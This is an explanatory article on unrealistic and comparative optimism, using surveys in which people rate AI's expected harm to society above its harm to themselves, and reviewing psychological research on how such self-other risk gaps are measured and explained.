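# Unrealistic optimism about AI risk: why people expect AI to harm society more than themselves

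## What unrealistic optimism is and how it is measured

Unrealistic optimism is the expectation of a better personal future than the facts or the odds justify. The term comes from experiments that the psychologist Neil Weinstein published in 1980, and most research since then has dealt with illness, accidents, crime and divorce. Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) now show a similar pattern. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. More people expected a positive effect on themselves (23%) than on society (16%).

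More of these respondents expect AI to harm them personally than to benefit them, so they are pessimistic about themselves, but less so than about society. Part of the difference also comes from uncertainty, since 19% were unsure how AI would affect their own lives, compared with 13% for society. In every age group, more people expect harm to society than to themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), the gap is 11 points among people under 30 and 7 points among those 65 and over, 29% of whom were unsure about the effect on themselves.

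Two percentages from one sample are not enough to work out how many people expect AI to harm society but not themselves. The nine-point difference would arise if 9% of adults held that view and nobody held the reverse, but also if 40% held it and 31% held the reverse. Telling these cases apart requires comparing each person's two answers.

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and exercises on reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society before they read about any particular danger. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that 54% gave the same rating to both, 43% were more concerned for society, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. The average difference was modest, about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Clearer Thinking recruited participants through its own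 online platform, whereas Pew builds its panel to represent all US adults, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that far more people were more concerned for society than for themselves.

### Two different gaps

The self–other gap is the difference between the risk people assign to themselves and the risk they assign to another person or to the average person. For example, if a translator puts her own chance of losing her job to AI within five years at 10% and the average translator's at 30%, her self–other gap is 20 percentage points. Both numbers describe the same kind of event happening to one individual, so she can subtract one from the other, and a statistician with good enough data could check both.

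The personal–societal gap is the difference between how serious people judge a hazard to be for society and how serious they judge it to be for themselves. Suppose a man thinks that 1% of adults will lose their savings to AI-assisted fraud next year, and that he is as likely to be a victim as anyone else. His self–other gap is zero. In a country of 250 million adults, his estimate implies 2.5 million victims. He may well consider that a grave national problem but his own 1% risk tolerable, which gives him a wide personal–societal gap even though he has made no mistake.

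A person can also have a self–other gap without a personal–societal gap. For example, a student might think he is less likely than his classmates to rely too heavily on a chatbot, but consider the habit trivial for anyone.

Some hazards to society have almost no personal equivalent. Participants in the Clearer Thinking study worried most about misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. Scams take money from individual victims, but misinformation, as Travis M. defines it, undermines public trust and democratic processes, and a person who fears that may find it hard to say how it would harm her personally.

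Pew and Clearer Thinking both compared the self with society, and neither asked about the average person. Most psychological research on unrealistic optimism concerns the self–other gap, so applying its findings to the AI surveys requires some care. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a study of COVID-19, distinguishes the belief that one's future will be better than other people's from "egocentric impact perception", the belief that outside circumstances such as new laws or tougher competition affect oneself more than others. The second belief could lead people to expect the opposite of what optimism predicts, since AI is an outside circumstance for most of them. Someone could consistently believe that AI is less likely to take his job than his colleague's and that, whatever AI does to their trade, it will affect him more.

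### Asking once or asking twice

Researchers measure the self–other gap in two main ways, which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, call direct and indirect. In the direct method, people answer one question about how likely an event is to happen to them compared with others of their age and sex, typically on a scale from −3 (much less likely than most people) to +3 (much more likely), with a midpoint for "the same". If the event is unwelcome and the average answer is below the midpoint, the group shows comparative optimism, meaning its members rate their own risk below that of the average comparable person, whether or not the rating is mistaken.

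In the indirect method, people answer two separate questions, one about their own risk and one about the risk of the average person of their age and sex, on a scale from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100. The researcher subtracts the first estimate from the second, and a positive difference counts as comparative optimism.

The direct question is quick and suits people who are not used to numerical scales, but it doesn't separate a person's estimate of her own risk from her estimate of other people's. An answer of −2 could come from someone who thinks she is nearly safe and others are at ordinary risk, or from someone who thinks she is at ordinary risk and others are in serious danger. The difference matters because someone who only exaggerates the danger to others may still look after herself perfectly well.

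Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found a neat case of this when they obtained the data of two experiments on mood. The experimenters had put students into a happy, sad or neutral mood and asked each of them to rate both their own risk of various misfortunes and the typical student's. Happy students showed a wider gap than neutral ones. Their estimates of their own risk, however, had hardly moved. They had raised their estimates for the typical student. With a direct question, the experimenters would have recorded the same students as more optimistic and had no way of knowing which half of the comparison had changed. (The samples were small, one of them very small.)

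The size of the gap also depends on the questionnaire. Some evidence suggests that gaps are larger with the direct method than with the indirect one, and larger on scales with few answer options than on scales with many, though not every study finds these differences. A figure for how optimistic people are is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question wording and the answer scale.

Clearer Thinking used an indirect comparison, with society in place of the average person. Participants rated their concern for their own lives and for society separately, so each rating can be examined on its own. For their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35% chose one of the two highest. For society, 21% chose a low level and 55% a high one.

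### When optimism counts as unrealistic

Neither method by itself shows that any particular person is wrong, so Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues (2002), in *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism*, prefer the term "comparative optimism". They argue that "unrealistic" implies a check against an objective criterion, while researchers who used the word had often compared people's forecasts for themselves only with their forecasts for others. The word also implies that people misjudge their own prospects, when they may instead misjudge other people's. The few studies that compared estimates with actual risks seem to point mostly to errors about other people, according to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd.

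*What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) uses a classification from Shepperd, Klein, Waters and Weinstein (2013) that makes two distinctions. One is between absolute and comparative optimism. A person is unrealistically optimistic in the absolute sense if she puts her own risk below what an objective measure gives, and in the comparative sense if she underestimates her risk relative to other people's. Someone can be too optimistic in one sense and too pessimistic in the other. In the standard example, a woman may wrongly rate her risk of breast cancer as lower than other women's, yet still put it higher than a risk calculator would.

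The other distinction is between an error in one person and an error somewhere in a group. To show that a particular person is wrong, a researcher has to know that person's risk. This is sometimes easy, since smokers who rate their risk from smoking below that of non-smokers are mistaken. But a smoker who rates his risk below that of other smokers may be right, because he may smoke less or have genes that lower his risk. A researcher can show that a group contains an error without knowing each person's risk. Jefferson and colleagues reason that if 70% of people consider themselves less likely than the average person to divorce, some of them must be wrong, although nobody can say which ones.

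Together, the two distinctions give four claims, each with its own standard. One standard is the base rate, the share of a population that suffers an event in a given period. The examples here are invented.

| Claim of error | What the researcher must compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, one person | Her estimate with her own objective risk | A paralegal puts her chance of losing her job to AI at 5%; a sound model of her job gives 20% |
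| Absolute, group | The average estimate with the base rate | 1,000 paralegals expect a 5% risk on average; 200 of them lose their jobs |
| Comparative, one person | Her claimed standing with her actual standing among her peers | She calls herself safer than the average paralegal; her tasks are easier to automate than most |
| Comparative, group | The average claimed standing with "same as average" | The 1,000 rate themselves, on average, as safer than the average paralegal |

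The last row shows why the group comparison is popular. Researchers can use it without records of who later fell ill or lost a job, as long as they assume that the respondents are a representative sample of the group they compared themselves with. If the 1,000 paralegals all came from unusually secure firms, for example, their optimistic average could be correct.

A good outcome does not by itself show that a person's estimate of their risk was realistic. Jefferson and colleagues give the example of a man who believes he has an even chance of throwing a six with a fair die. He is wrong, even if he throws a six. Similarly, a paralegal who put her risk of losing her job at 5% and kept it may still have been far too optimistic. If she had simply predicted that she would keep her job, keeping it would have made her prediction correct. For most events in life, the objective odds are also uncertain.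 If a man whose actuarial risk of a heart attack is 60% estimates it at 30% and never has one, he may have been unrealistic, or the actuaries may have left out something about him.

Jefferson and colleagues therefore distinguish false beliefs from irrational ones, which are poorly supported by the person's own evidence or maintained against the evidence. An observer can sometimes show that a belief is irrational before the outcome is known. For forecasts about AI that reach 20 years ahead, irrationality is often the only one of these two faults that an observer can identify now.

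The philosopher Owen Flanagan has raised a further doubt, that people who give optimistic answers may be expressing a hope rather than a belief. A hope can be unlikely to come true without being a mistake. Jefferson and colleagues reply that people act on these answers as they act on beliefs, for instance when they go without health insurance because they assume they will stay healthy. This reply is persuasive for insurance but weaker for a survey question about the next two decades of AI, because a respondent may never have acted on the answer.

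By these standards, the AI surveys fall well short of demonstrating unrealistic optimism. Gottfried and colleagues report whether people expected a good or a bad effect, and Travis M. reports how concerned people were. Neither survey's comparison of self and society includes probability estimates to compare with a base rate, and no base rate exists yet for 2046. People's answers about themselves and about society can also both be right, because a society can be worse off while most of its members escape serious harm. If AI harms 31% of Americans, the personal forecasts, taken together, will have been about right.

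Unrealistic optimism is easy to confuse with two related ideas. Dispositional optimism is a personality trait, a general tendency to expect good things, and most studies find little or no correlation between it and comparative optimism. The better-than-average effect concerns how people judge themselves now, rather than what they expect to happen to them. In one survey, 94% of college professors said they did above-average work.

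### Perceived invulnerability

Perceived invulnerability is the belief that a harm that happens to others will not happen to oneself. It is a stronger belief than comparative optimism. A translator who thinks she has a 10% chance of losing her job, and that her colleagues have a 30% chance, is comparatively optimistic, but she still thinks it could happen to her.

The idea owes much to the psychologist Linda Perloff. Shepperd and colleagues list her phrase "illusions of unique invulnerability" among the older names for comparative optimism. Perloff contrasted universal vulnerability, the belief that a misfortune is about as likely to happen to oneself as to anyone else, with unique vulnerability, the belief that one is a likelier target than others, which someone might hold after a burglary. People who have never been victims often believe instead that they are less at risk than most others.

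People who rate their own risk from AI as equally low may rate other people's risk differently. One man thinks he will never lose money to a phone scam that uses a cloned voice because he believes such scams are rare. Another believes they are common but thinks he is too sharp to fall for one. Only the second man thinks he is uniquely invulnerable, and a pollster who asked each man only about his own risk could not tell them apart.

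Researchers disagree about what produces these gaps. One view is that people underrate their own risk, because it is pleasant to believe they are safe or because they overrate their control over events. Another is that the gap is a by-product of how researchers measure it, or an accurate report from people who really are safer. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) supports this second view with five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts and found no remaining bias. A third view is that people judge themselves and society from different information, because they know their own work, habits and plans at first hand but learn about the rest of the country largely through the news.

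## The view that people underrate their own risk

The argument that this gap comes from people underrating their own risk begins with two studies that Neil Weinstein published in 1980. In the first, he gave 258 college students a list of 42 events, some welcome, such as owning a home or living past 80, and some unwelcome, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. For each event, the students estimated how far their own chances differed from their classmates'. If the estimates had been accurate, the differences would have averaged zero. Instead, the students rated their own chances above average for the welcome events and below average for the unwelcome ones.

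Weinstein had also predicted which events would produce the most optimism. He expected people to be more optimistic the more they wanted or dreaded an event, and the more they thought they could do to bring it about or prevent it. He expected them to feel especially safe from misfortunes they associated with a certain kind of victim. He also expected people to rate their own chances of an event, good or bad, as higher if it seemed more probable or if they had already experienced it. For a misfortune, that would mean less optimism. The results supported all five predictions, although the pattern differed between good and bad events.

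The optimism is linked to things that plausibly shape how people think about their future, which makes the theory harder to dismiss than if the averages were the only evidence. The evidence is still not conclusive, because Harris and Hahn argue in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) that unbiased answers can look optimistic for purely statistical reasons.

Weinstein suspected that people are optimistic because they think of the things in their own favour and forget that others may have just as many. In his second study, one group of students listed the factors that they thought influenced their own chances of eight future events, and a second group read such lists. The readers were significantly less optimistic about the same events, but still optimistic. Ignorance of other people's advantages therefore seems to explain part of the effect. The rest could come from a wish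 to feel safe, or from a stranger's good habits being less vivid on paper than one's own.

This optimism is not limited to students, whose confidence might have come from being young and mostly healthy. For *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (1987), Weinstein asked a random sample of 296 residents of central New Jersey to compare their own risk from 32 hazards with their peers'. He found the same tendency across age groups, sexes, education levels and occupations. People were most optimistic about hazards they thought would have affected them already if they were ever going to. Weinstein notes that this belief is often wrong. It would be a particularly poor guide to a technology that is changing quickly. A bookkeeper whose job has survived three years of chatbots may expect it to survive the next three, but she will be competing with different chatbots by then.

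### The wish to feel safe

The most familiar explanation is that people believe they are safe because the belief is pleasant and reduces anxiety. If so, people should be more optimistic about more unpleasant events, and there is some evidence that they are. Shepperd and colleagues cite a study in which students who considered divorce especially stressful were less likely to expect their own marriage to end in one. In another, people who considered a disease serious were more likely to rate their own chance of catching it as below average. Both findings are correlations, and the causation in the second could be reversed, because people with good reason to feel safe from a disease may find it easier to admit how bad it is.

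In a 1996 experiment, Rothman, Klein and Weinstein told one group of participants the average person's true risk of various misfortunes, a second group figures that were 50% too low, and a third group figures that were 50% too high. The higher the figures participants read, the higher they estimated their own risk. Shepperd and colleagues see this as a sign that people want to compare well with others, and so adjust their own estimates when the average changes.

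Participants may have had a sound reason to lower their estimates, since anyone who learns that an illness is rarer than they thought has good reason to think their own risk is lower too. It is more telling that participants who read the falsely low averages still rated their own risk above them, and so showed no comparative optimism. They seem to have had some idea of their real risk, and they did not go far below it just to compare well with others. If a wish to feel safe affects people's estimates, it does so within the limits of what they find credible.

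People also want to avoid being caught out by bad news, which can work against the wish to believe they are safe. In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) told students that some of them would receive an additional bill from their university because of a billing error. Over three experiments, students who were short of money consistently expected the worst when they predicted whether they would get the bill, while students who could afford it did not. On the simplest version of the theory, the students who were short of money should have been the most eager to believe they were safe, because they had the most to lose.

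### Attention to one's own case

Weinstein's second study suggested that people neglect other people's chances when they compare themselves with others. Kruger and Burrus's 2004 paper, *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, pointed out that this neglect can also make people too pessimistic. Most people will catch flu in the next few years. Someone who thinks only about his own chances will notice that he is quite likely to catch it, and may answer that he is likelier than average, forgetting that the average person is quite likely to catch it too. With a rare illness, the same habit makes him feel safer than average. People who think this way should therefore be too optimistic about rare misfortunes and too pessimistic about common ones, with the reverse for welcome events.

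The two psychologists asked 50 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 28 events with those of the average person on their course. The events included common ones paired with rare ones of the same kind. The scores below show the distance from the midpoint of a seven-point scale. A positive score means the students thought the event was more likely to happen to them than to the average classmate.

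| Common event | Score | Rare event | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | +1.24 | Owning an aeroplane | −1.26 |
| Starting salary above $25,000 | +1.08 | Starting salary above $250,000 | −0.58 |
| A ticket for driving too fast | +0.70 | A ticket for driving too slowly | −1.20 |
| A broken heart before 40 | +0.58 | A heart attack before 40 | −0.70 |
| A car accident | +0.14 | A boating accident | −1.49 |

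The results went in the predicted direction for 27 of the 28 events. The students' comparisons also followed their estimates of their own chances (partial correlation 0.66) much more closely than their estimates of their classmates' chances (−0.15). The pessimism was fairly weak, though. Of the seven common misfortunes, only the speeding ticket and the broken heart scored reliably above the midpoint.

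In a second study, with 101 students and 36 events, Kruger and Burrus asked for a comparison with the median student, the one in the exact middle. They used the median because most people can be below the average in a lopsided distribution, as when a few reckless drivers have most of the accidents, but no more than half of a group can be below the median. The pattern held for 35 of the 36 events. Half of the students instead judged how likely the median student was to experience each event compared with themselves. These students gave more weight to the median student's chances than to their own, so some of the neglect of others comes from which person the question puts first.

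When the students estimated their own chances and the median student's separately, the pessimism disappeared. They put their own chances about 1 percentage point below the median student's for a common misfortune and about 4 points below for a rare one. Kruger and Burrus think that separate questions make people consider the other person, and that the remaining optimism probably comes from wishful thinking.

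This limits what neglect of others can explain about views of AI risk, because the surveys ask about the self and about others or society separately. Asking people to compare themselves with others directly might even give the opposite result. If most office workers expect AI to change their job, and think mainly about their own job when they answer, many will say that AI is more likely to change their job than the average person's.

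### Control and the typical victim

People also feel safer from dangers they think they can do something about. In the New Jersey survey, people were more optimistic about hazards they thought were more preventable. The psychologist Frank McKenna tested the idea more directly in 1993 by asking people about their chances of being in a road accident, once as the driver and once as a passenger. They thought they were less at risk than average only as drivers.

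*When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found an even sharper contrast among about 1,000 people who estimated several risks for themselves and their peers. On average, they put their own chance of infection at 33 out of 100 and their peers' at 42. For the risk of dying once infected, the two averages were nearly identical, at 11.3 and 11.4. Perceived control predicts this result, because people can avoid infection by staying at home but can do little by willpower to survive it. The wish to feel safe does not predict it by itself, since people have the most reason to wish away the risk of death.

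People's confidence in their own control may be justified, since a careful driver is safer than a careless one. If they are mistaken, it is because they exaggerate how much their own care achieves or assume that other people are less careful. A man who agrees on a password with his family to protect against voice-cloning fraud has lowered his risk, but he may be wrong to think that few other families have done the same.

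The last mechanism is comparison with a stereotypical victim. Someone who hears "alcoholic" or "victim of a phone scam" may picture a particular sort of person, see no resemblance and conclude that he is safe. The stereotype may have little to do with who actually suffers. Linda Perloff and Barbara Fetzer found in 1986 that people felt much safer than "the average person" but saw less of a difference between themselves and someone close to them. One explanation is that people can imagine "the average person" as someone who fits the stereotype, but know a close friend too well to do the same. An accountant who pictures a call-centre worker when she reads about AI and jobs might feel safe for the same reason.

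None of these mechanisms makes people underrate their own risk in absolute terms. In *Why Everyone Thinks They're Safer Than Average*, Greenwood describes a study in which people who considered themselves safer than others from tornadoes put their likelihood of being affected by one at slightly over 10%. The annual chance of a tornado striking their area was under 1%, and the researchers concluded that these optimists were overestimating the threat more than tenfold. That is probably too harsh, because the respondents were thinking of the future, not a single year, and an annual risk of 1% adds up to about 10% over a decade. Even so, it is hard to say they underrated their own risk, since they were optimistic only in comparing themselves with others.

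### When people turn pessimistic

The four mechanisms give different predictions about different kinds of misfortune. In the table, "optimism" means rating one's own risk below the average person's.

| Mechanism | Common misfortune | Rare misfortune | Misfortune nobody can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to feel safe | Optimism | Optimism | Optimism, unless bad news seems close |
| Attention to one's own case | Pessimism, if the question asks for a direct comparison | Optimism | Depends only on how common it is |
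| Perceived control | Optimism if people think they can prevent it | Optimism if people think they can prevent it | No optimism |
| Image of a typical victim | Little optimism, since victims are so varied | Optimism if there is a stereotype | Little optimism if it strikes at random |

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 provided a test. The radioactive cloud reached the Polish city of Opole on 30 April, and on 5 May the psychologist Dariusz Dolinski and his colleagues questioned students there, in a study published in 1987. The students compared their own risk of several misfortunes with that of the average student of their sex. They were optimistic, as usual, about cancer, heart attacks, burglary and traffic accidents, but most thought they were more likely than the average student to get radiation sickness. The difference was small for the next month and much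 larger for the next year and the next five years. Dolinski's group called this unrealistic pessimism.

The students were still optimistic about everyday dangers, and even about cancer, which radiation can cause, so general gloom does not explain their pessimism about fallout. Fallout differed from the other hazards in that the students could do little about it, it threatened everybody in the city, and it had no typical victim. Explanations based on perceived control and on the image of a typical victim both predict that optimism should disappear under these conditions, and attention to one's own case can explain why it turned into pessimism. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that people always find a way to feel safer than others.

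Dolinski and a colleague found that the pessimism faded within weeks, and most students again thought that others were more likely to fall ill. Burger and Palmer found a similar change after the 1989 California earthquake. Shortly after it, people thought they were more likely than the average person to be hurt in a natural disaster, but three months later they thought they were less likely. Marie Helweg-Larsen, however, repeatedly questioned students at the University of California, Los Angeles, after the 1994 Northridge earthquake and found that for five months they rated their own risk from earthquakes no lower than other people's, while remaining optimistic about floods and other disasters. *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* (Izydorczak, Antoniuk and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the results differ because of the wording of the questions. Burger and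 Palmer had asked about natural disasters in general, so their respondents' recovered optimism may have been about disasters other than earthquakes.

### A pandemic followed for a year

Dolinski, Dolinska and colleagues (2020) expected pessimism again because COVID-19, like Chernobyl, was new, sudden and a danger to everybody. In *Unrealistic Optimism in the Time of Coronavirus Pandemic*, they questioned 171 students, mostly women, in three rounds in early March 2020, starting just before Poland announced its first case. The students instead thought from the beginning that they were less likely than others to catch the virus, and this did not change as the first cases came in.

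Universities then closed, which ended the student rounds, but members of the group were already following 120 employees of a telecommunications company in Wrocław. All had degrees and programming-related jobs. Izydorczak and colleagues questioned them 16 times between 1 March 2020 and 3 March 2021, and nobody dropped out. Each time, the employees rated on a scale from 1 to 11 how likely they were to be infected and how likely an average person of their age and sex was to be. Over the year, their ratings averaged 4.8 for themselves and 6.2 for the average person.

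The gap between how people rated their own risk and how they rated others' appeared in 13 of the 16 rounds. It was missing in the first round, before Poland had a case, when hardly anyone thought infection was likely for anybody, and in the fourth and fifth, in April and May 2020, when people rated the danger highest. On average, people never became pessimistic about their own risk relative to others'. Not everyone shared the optimistic bias. About half of all answers gave the same rating to oneself and to others, while 36% put oneself at lower risk and 13% at higher risk.

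If people feel safer than others in order to avoid fear, the gap should widen as the danger grows. In Poland, Izydorczak and colleagues found that the gap was only weakly related to daily numbers of infections and deaths, so they at first doubted this motive. But the gap also widened when the government tightened its restrictions. They reasoned that a closed school or shop is a more noticeable sign of danger than a statistic, so the wish to feel safe may have contributed after all.

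A less psychological explanation is that the employees were safer than average. They may well have been, since they worked from home for most of the year while many Poles of the same age and sex were driving buses or serving customers. A lockdown that kept programmers at home while nurses and shop assistants went to work could have increased that advantage. The researchers found that people's movements in the local community did not predict the gap, but those movements are weak evidence of the employees' own contacts. The study is strong evidence that comparative optimism can survive a year of bad news about a danger to all of society, but much weaker evidence that these 120 people were wrong about their own risk.

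The difference from Chernobyl fits the perceived-control explanation fairly well. People could protect themselves from infection by wearing masks, washing their hands and staying at home, and they knew how careful they were being but only occasionally saw how careful others were. They had fewer ways to protect themselves from fallout. AI probably falls between the two. Workers can learn to use the new tools and families can guard against fraud, but neither can do much about AI's effects on the economy or elections.

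### Poles on artificial intelligence

In September and October 2025, SWPS University in Warsaw, where several of the COVID-19 researchers work, asked a representative sample of 1,029 Polish adults similar questions about AI. The university published the results in *To nie mnie zastapi AI* ("It's not me that AI will replace"), by the psychologist Paweł Muniak. Respondents rated how likely AI was to negatively affect someone's work or private life in the coming months or years, from 0 (completely impossible) to 100 (quite certain). They gave ratings for themselves or those closest to them, the average person in their city, the average citizen of their country and the average person in the world.

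Ratings rose with distance from the respondent. Compared with ratings for "you or your closest", they were 1.2 points higher for the average person in the city, 2.4 points higher for the average citizen and 3.7 points higher for the average person in the world. Each increase was statistically significant but small. Women's ratings were 4.9 points higher than men's across the four questions, a larger gap than the one between "you or your closest" and the average person in the world. The COVID-19 gaps were also larger, at about 9 points out of 100 for infection in the study of 1,000 people and the equivalent of 14 points among the Wrocław employees.

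The wording of the question about "you or your closest" may have shrunk the gap. It covers family and friends, and AI is more likely to harm at least one person in a group than any particular member. If a woman and four people close to her each had an independent 20% chance of harm, the chance that at least one of the five would be harmed would be 67%. Respondents who took the question literally should therefore have rated this risk much higher than the average citizen's. They rated it lower, so the gap for the respondent alone could be wider than 2.4 points. But many people probably did not read the question so literally, and the survey did not measure how they would have rated themselves alone.

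A strength of the sample is that it represents Polish adults, so the average risk respondents assign to themselves should equal the risk they assign to the average citizen. If they rate their own risk lower on average, at least some respondents are wrong, whatever AI eventually does. This reasoning does not extend to comparisons with the average person in the world, since Poles might be safer or less safe than people elsewhere.

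The optimism does extend to people's home cities, which is a problem for the view that the error is about oneself. The respondents' home towns together make up the country, so their risk ratings for the average person in their own town should average out to the rating for the average citizen. They were 1.2 points lower. About half of the 2.4-point gap between self and citizen therefore comes from the difference between town and country, which does not involve the respondent. People may want to feel that the place where they live is safe, too. A simpler possibility is that the ratings depend on group size. *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* found in experiments that people rate the average member of a group as more at risk when the group is larger. Family, city, country and world are successively larger groups, so this effect alone could produce the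 whole Polish pattern. The mistake would then be about other people, and whether anyone underrates their own risk would remain an open question.

Muniak favours the psychological explanation. He found no evidence that the pattern depended on age, education or employment, and concludes that it reflects a general way of dealing with uncertain risks rather than people's circumstances. This agrees with Weinstein's findings in New Jersey. But the gaps were one to four points, so a survey of this size could easily miss differences between groups, especially as only 64 respondents were still studying and 134 were out of work. The survey also did not measure any of the proposed mechanisms, for example by asking people how much they thought they could do to protect themselves. And "a negative effect on work or private life" could mean anything from losing a job to being annoyed by an automated phone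 menu, so even a complete record of what happens to these 1,029 people would not show which of them had been too optimistic.

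## The view that the gap is a statistical effect or an accurate reading

A group of people can look optimistic on a standard questionnaire even if each person knows exactly what will happen to them and answers honestly. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed this in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* with simulated respondents who had no wish to feel safe and no stereotypes about other people. They concluded that the usual results do not show whether people are optimistic about risk at all.

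Hahn and Harris (2014) mainly criticized the direct method, with its scale from −3 to +3. They grant that it seems intuitive to expect a large enough group's ratings to come out at "average". That expectation is sound if the scale is long enough, the sample is representative and people know how common the event is. Studies often fall short on all three conditions, especially when they ask about rare events, and most of the misfortunes psychologists ask about are rare.

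### Three effects in unbiased answers

Suppose a disease strikes 5 people in 100, and everybody knows whether they will get it. The 95 who will stay healthy have no risk, compared with an average of 5%, so they answer −1, meaning a little less likely than average. The 5 future patients would each have to answer +19 to balance them, but the scale stops at +3, so they circle +3 and the group's average is −0.80. A psychologist would record this as comparative optimism, even though everyone in the group judged their own risk correctly.

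The problem disappears if people can report the difference in percentage points. The 95 then answer −5, the 5 answer +95, and the average is zero. How much optimism the short scale creates also depends on how big a difference people need before they answer "a little less likely" instead of "the same". If the 95 had thought five points too small to count and circled 0, the average would have been +0.15, and the same group would have looked slightly pessimistic.

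A small sample can have a similar effect because it often contains too few future victims. If a psychologist questions 25 people about an event with a base rate of 5%, she can expect 1.25 victims. The chance that her sample contains none is 28%, and the chance of exactly one is 36%, so about 64% of such samples contain fewer victims than expected. The respondents in those samples are safer than the population they come from, and their honest answers will average below the midpoint however fine the scale is.

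The other 36% of samples contain too many victims, usually by a wider margin, so on a fine enough scale the errors cancel out over many studies. Small samples can therefore explain why more studies find optimism than pessimism, but not why the average across all of them is optimistic. The imbalance almost disappears in large samples. About 48% of samples of 1,000 people would contain too few victims and 46% too many.

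Harris and Hahn call the remaining effect base rate regression, which starts with errors about how common an event is. If the true rate is 5%, a guess can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high. Even random errors therefore tend to make the average guess for a rare event too high.

Overestimating everybody's risk can make people look optimistic about themselves, though the reason is less obvious. Imagine 1,000 people, 50 of whom will get a disease. Each has a personal clue, such as family history, that points to illness in 80% of those who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't. That gives 230 people a bad sign (40 of the future patients and 190 of the others) and 770 people a good one. Each person then combines their clue with their estimate of the base rate using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

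| What everyone thinks the base rate is | Own risk, given a bad sign | Own risk, given a good sign | Average estimate of own risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 17.4% | 1.3% | 5.0% | none |
| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 9.2% | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 16.0% | 4.0 points |

The gap appears because the disease is rarer than people think, so fewer of them have a bad sign than they would expect. They overestimate the base rate and so worry too much about themselves, but they still rate their own risk below the average person's. Harris and colleagues note that Moore and Small found this combination of absolute pessimism and comparative optimism in real respondents.

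These effects can arise only if people know, or think they know, something that sets them apart from others. Without such knowledge, they should all circle 0.

### When most people really are safer

People who rate their own risk from AI as below average may be right, because they often know something that sets them apart. For example, if AI threatens the jobs of 100 workers, 20 might do routine work and each have a 50% chance of losing their job, while the other 80 each have a 5% chance. The average risk is then 14%. If a pollster asks all 100 whether they are less likely than average to lose their job, 80 will correctly say yes.

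Jefferson and colleagues reasoned that if 70% of people think they are less likely than average to divorce, some of them must be wrong. That holds if "average" means the median person. But all 70% could be right if "average" refers to the mean risk and the other 30% have a much higher risk.

Unequal risk explains why most people call themselves safer than average, but it does not explain why their average estimate is lower for themselves than for the average person. If each of the 100 workers accurately estimates their own risk as a percentage, the estimates average 14%, which is also the average worker's actual risk. The explanation also requires the high-risk workers to know that they are at high risk. If they thought they belonged to the safe group, all 100 workers would call themselves safer than average, and 20 would be badly wrong.

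Accurate respondents would also produce several of the findings that psychologists have attributed to bias. One is that people feel especially safe from hazards they think they can prevent. The average risk of lung cancer, for example, combines the risks of smokers and non-smokers, so a non-smoker has good reason to rate his own risk as below average.

In an experiment by Weinstein and Lachendro, students were less optimistic after taking the perspective of "a typical student". Harris and colleagues point out that a few people at high risk raise the average risk of a rare misfortune, so the typical student's risk is below average and closer to that of the person making the comparison. The same reasoning might explain why people in Perloff and Fetzer's study felt only slightly safer than someone close to them, since most people's friends are also at low risk.

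### Looking for optimism that remains

Rare, welcome events can distinguish these explanations. If people believe what they want to believe, they should overrate their chances of experiencing such an event. If the gap is a statistical effect, they should rate their chances below average, because most people know they will never experience one.

Weinstein's students were optimistic about good events in 1980, but some of those events were fairly common, such as owning a home. Harris and colleagues therefore repeated his study with 102 female students at Cardiff University and made many of the good events rarer, for example by changing "living past 80" to "living past 90". They used a scale from −5 to +5, which leaves more room for people at high risk. As usual, the students rated the bad events as less likely to happen to them than to the average student (−0.32), but they also rated the good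 events as less likely (−0.46).

The students rated their own comparative chances higher for events they thought were more common. They expected 72% of their fellow students to own a home, and rated their own comparative chances at +1.28. For a starting salary above £40,000, which they expected 13% to get, the rating was −1.38.

Kruger and Burrus had found much the same pattern and attributed it to people giving too little thought to others. The Cardiff study also asked the same students how common, controllable and desirable each event was. Perceived frequency accounted for 58% of the variation between events, perceived control added another 6%, and desirability by itself added nothing. Chambers and colleagues had found that desirability did matter, but they took the comparisons from one group and the event ratings from another.

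The Cardiff results cannot distinguish the statistical effects from neglect of other people. But Harris and colleagues question one piece of evidence for neglect, which is that people's comparisons are more closely related to their own chances than to other people's. They divided published estimates of people's own risk and the average person's risk, one by the other, a calculation that takes both into account. The resulting ratios were still more strongly related to people's own risk (a partial correlation of 0.81, ignoring the sign) than to the average person's (0.65). Kruger and Burrus found a much larger difference, though, so some neglect remains plausible.

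Harris and colleagues' other four studies avoided the statistical effects by giving everybody the same information. In one, 95 students looked at a grid of hospital beds in which black squares marked beds contaminated with an often fatal virus. Half estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and the other half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. Whether the true figure was 5%, 52% or 95%, the students' estimates for themselves were slightly higher than those for Sarah, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

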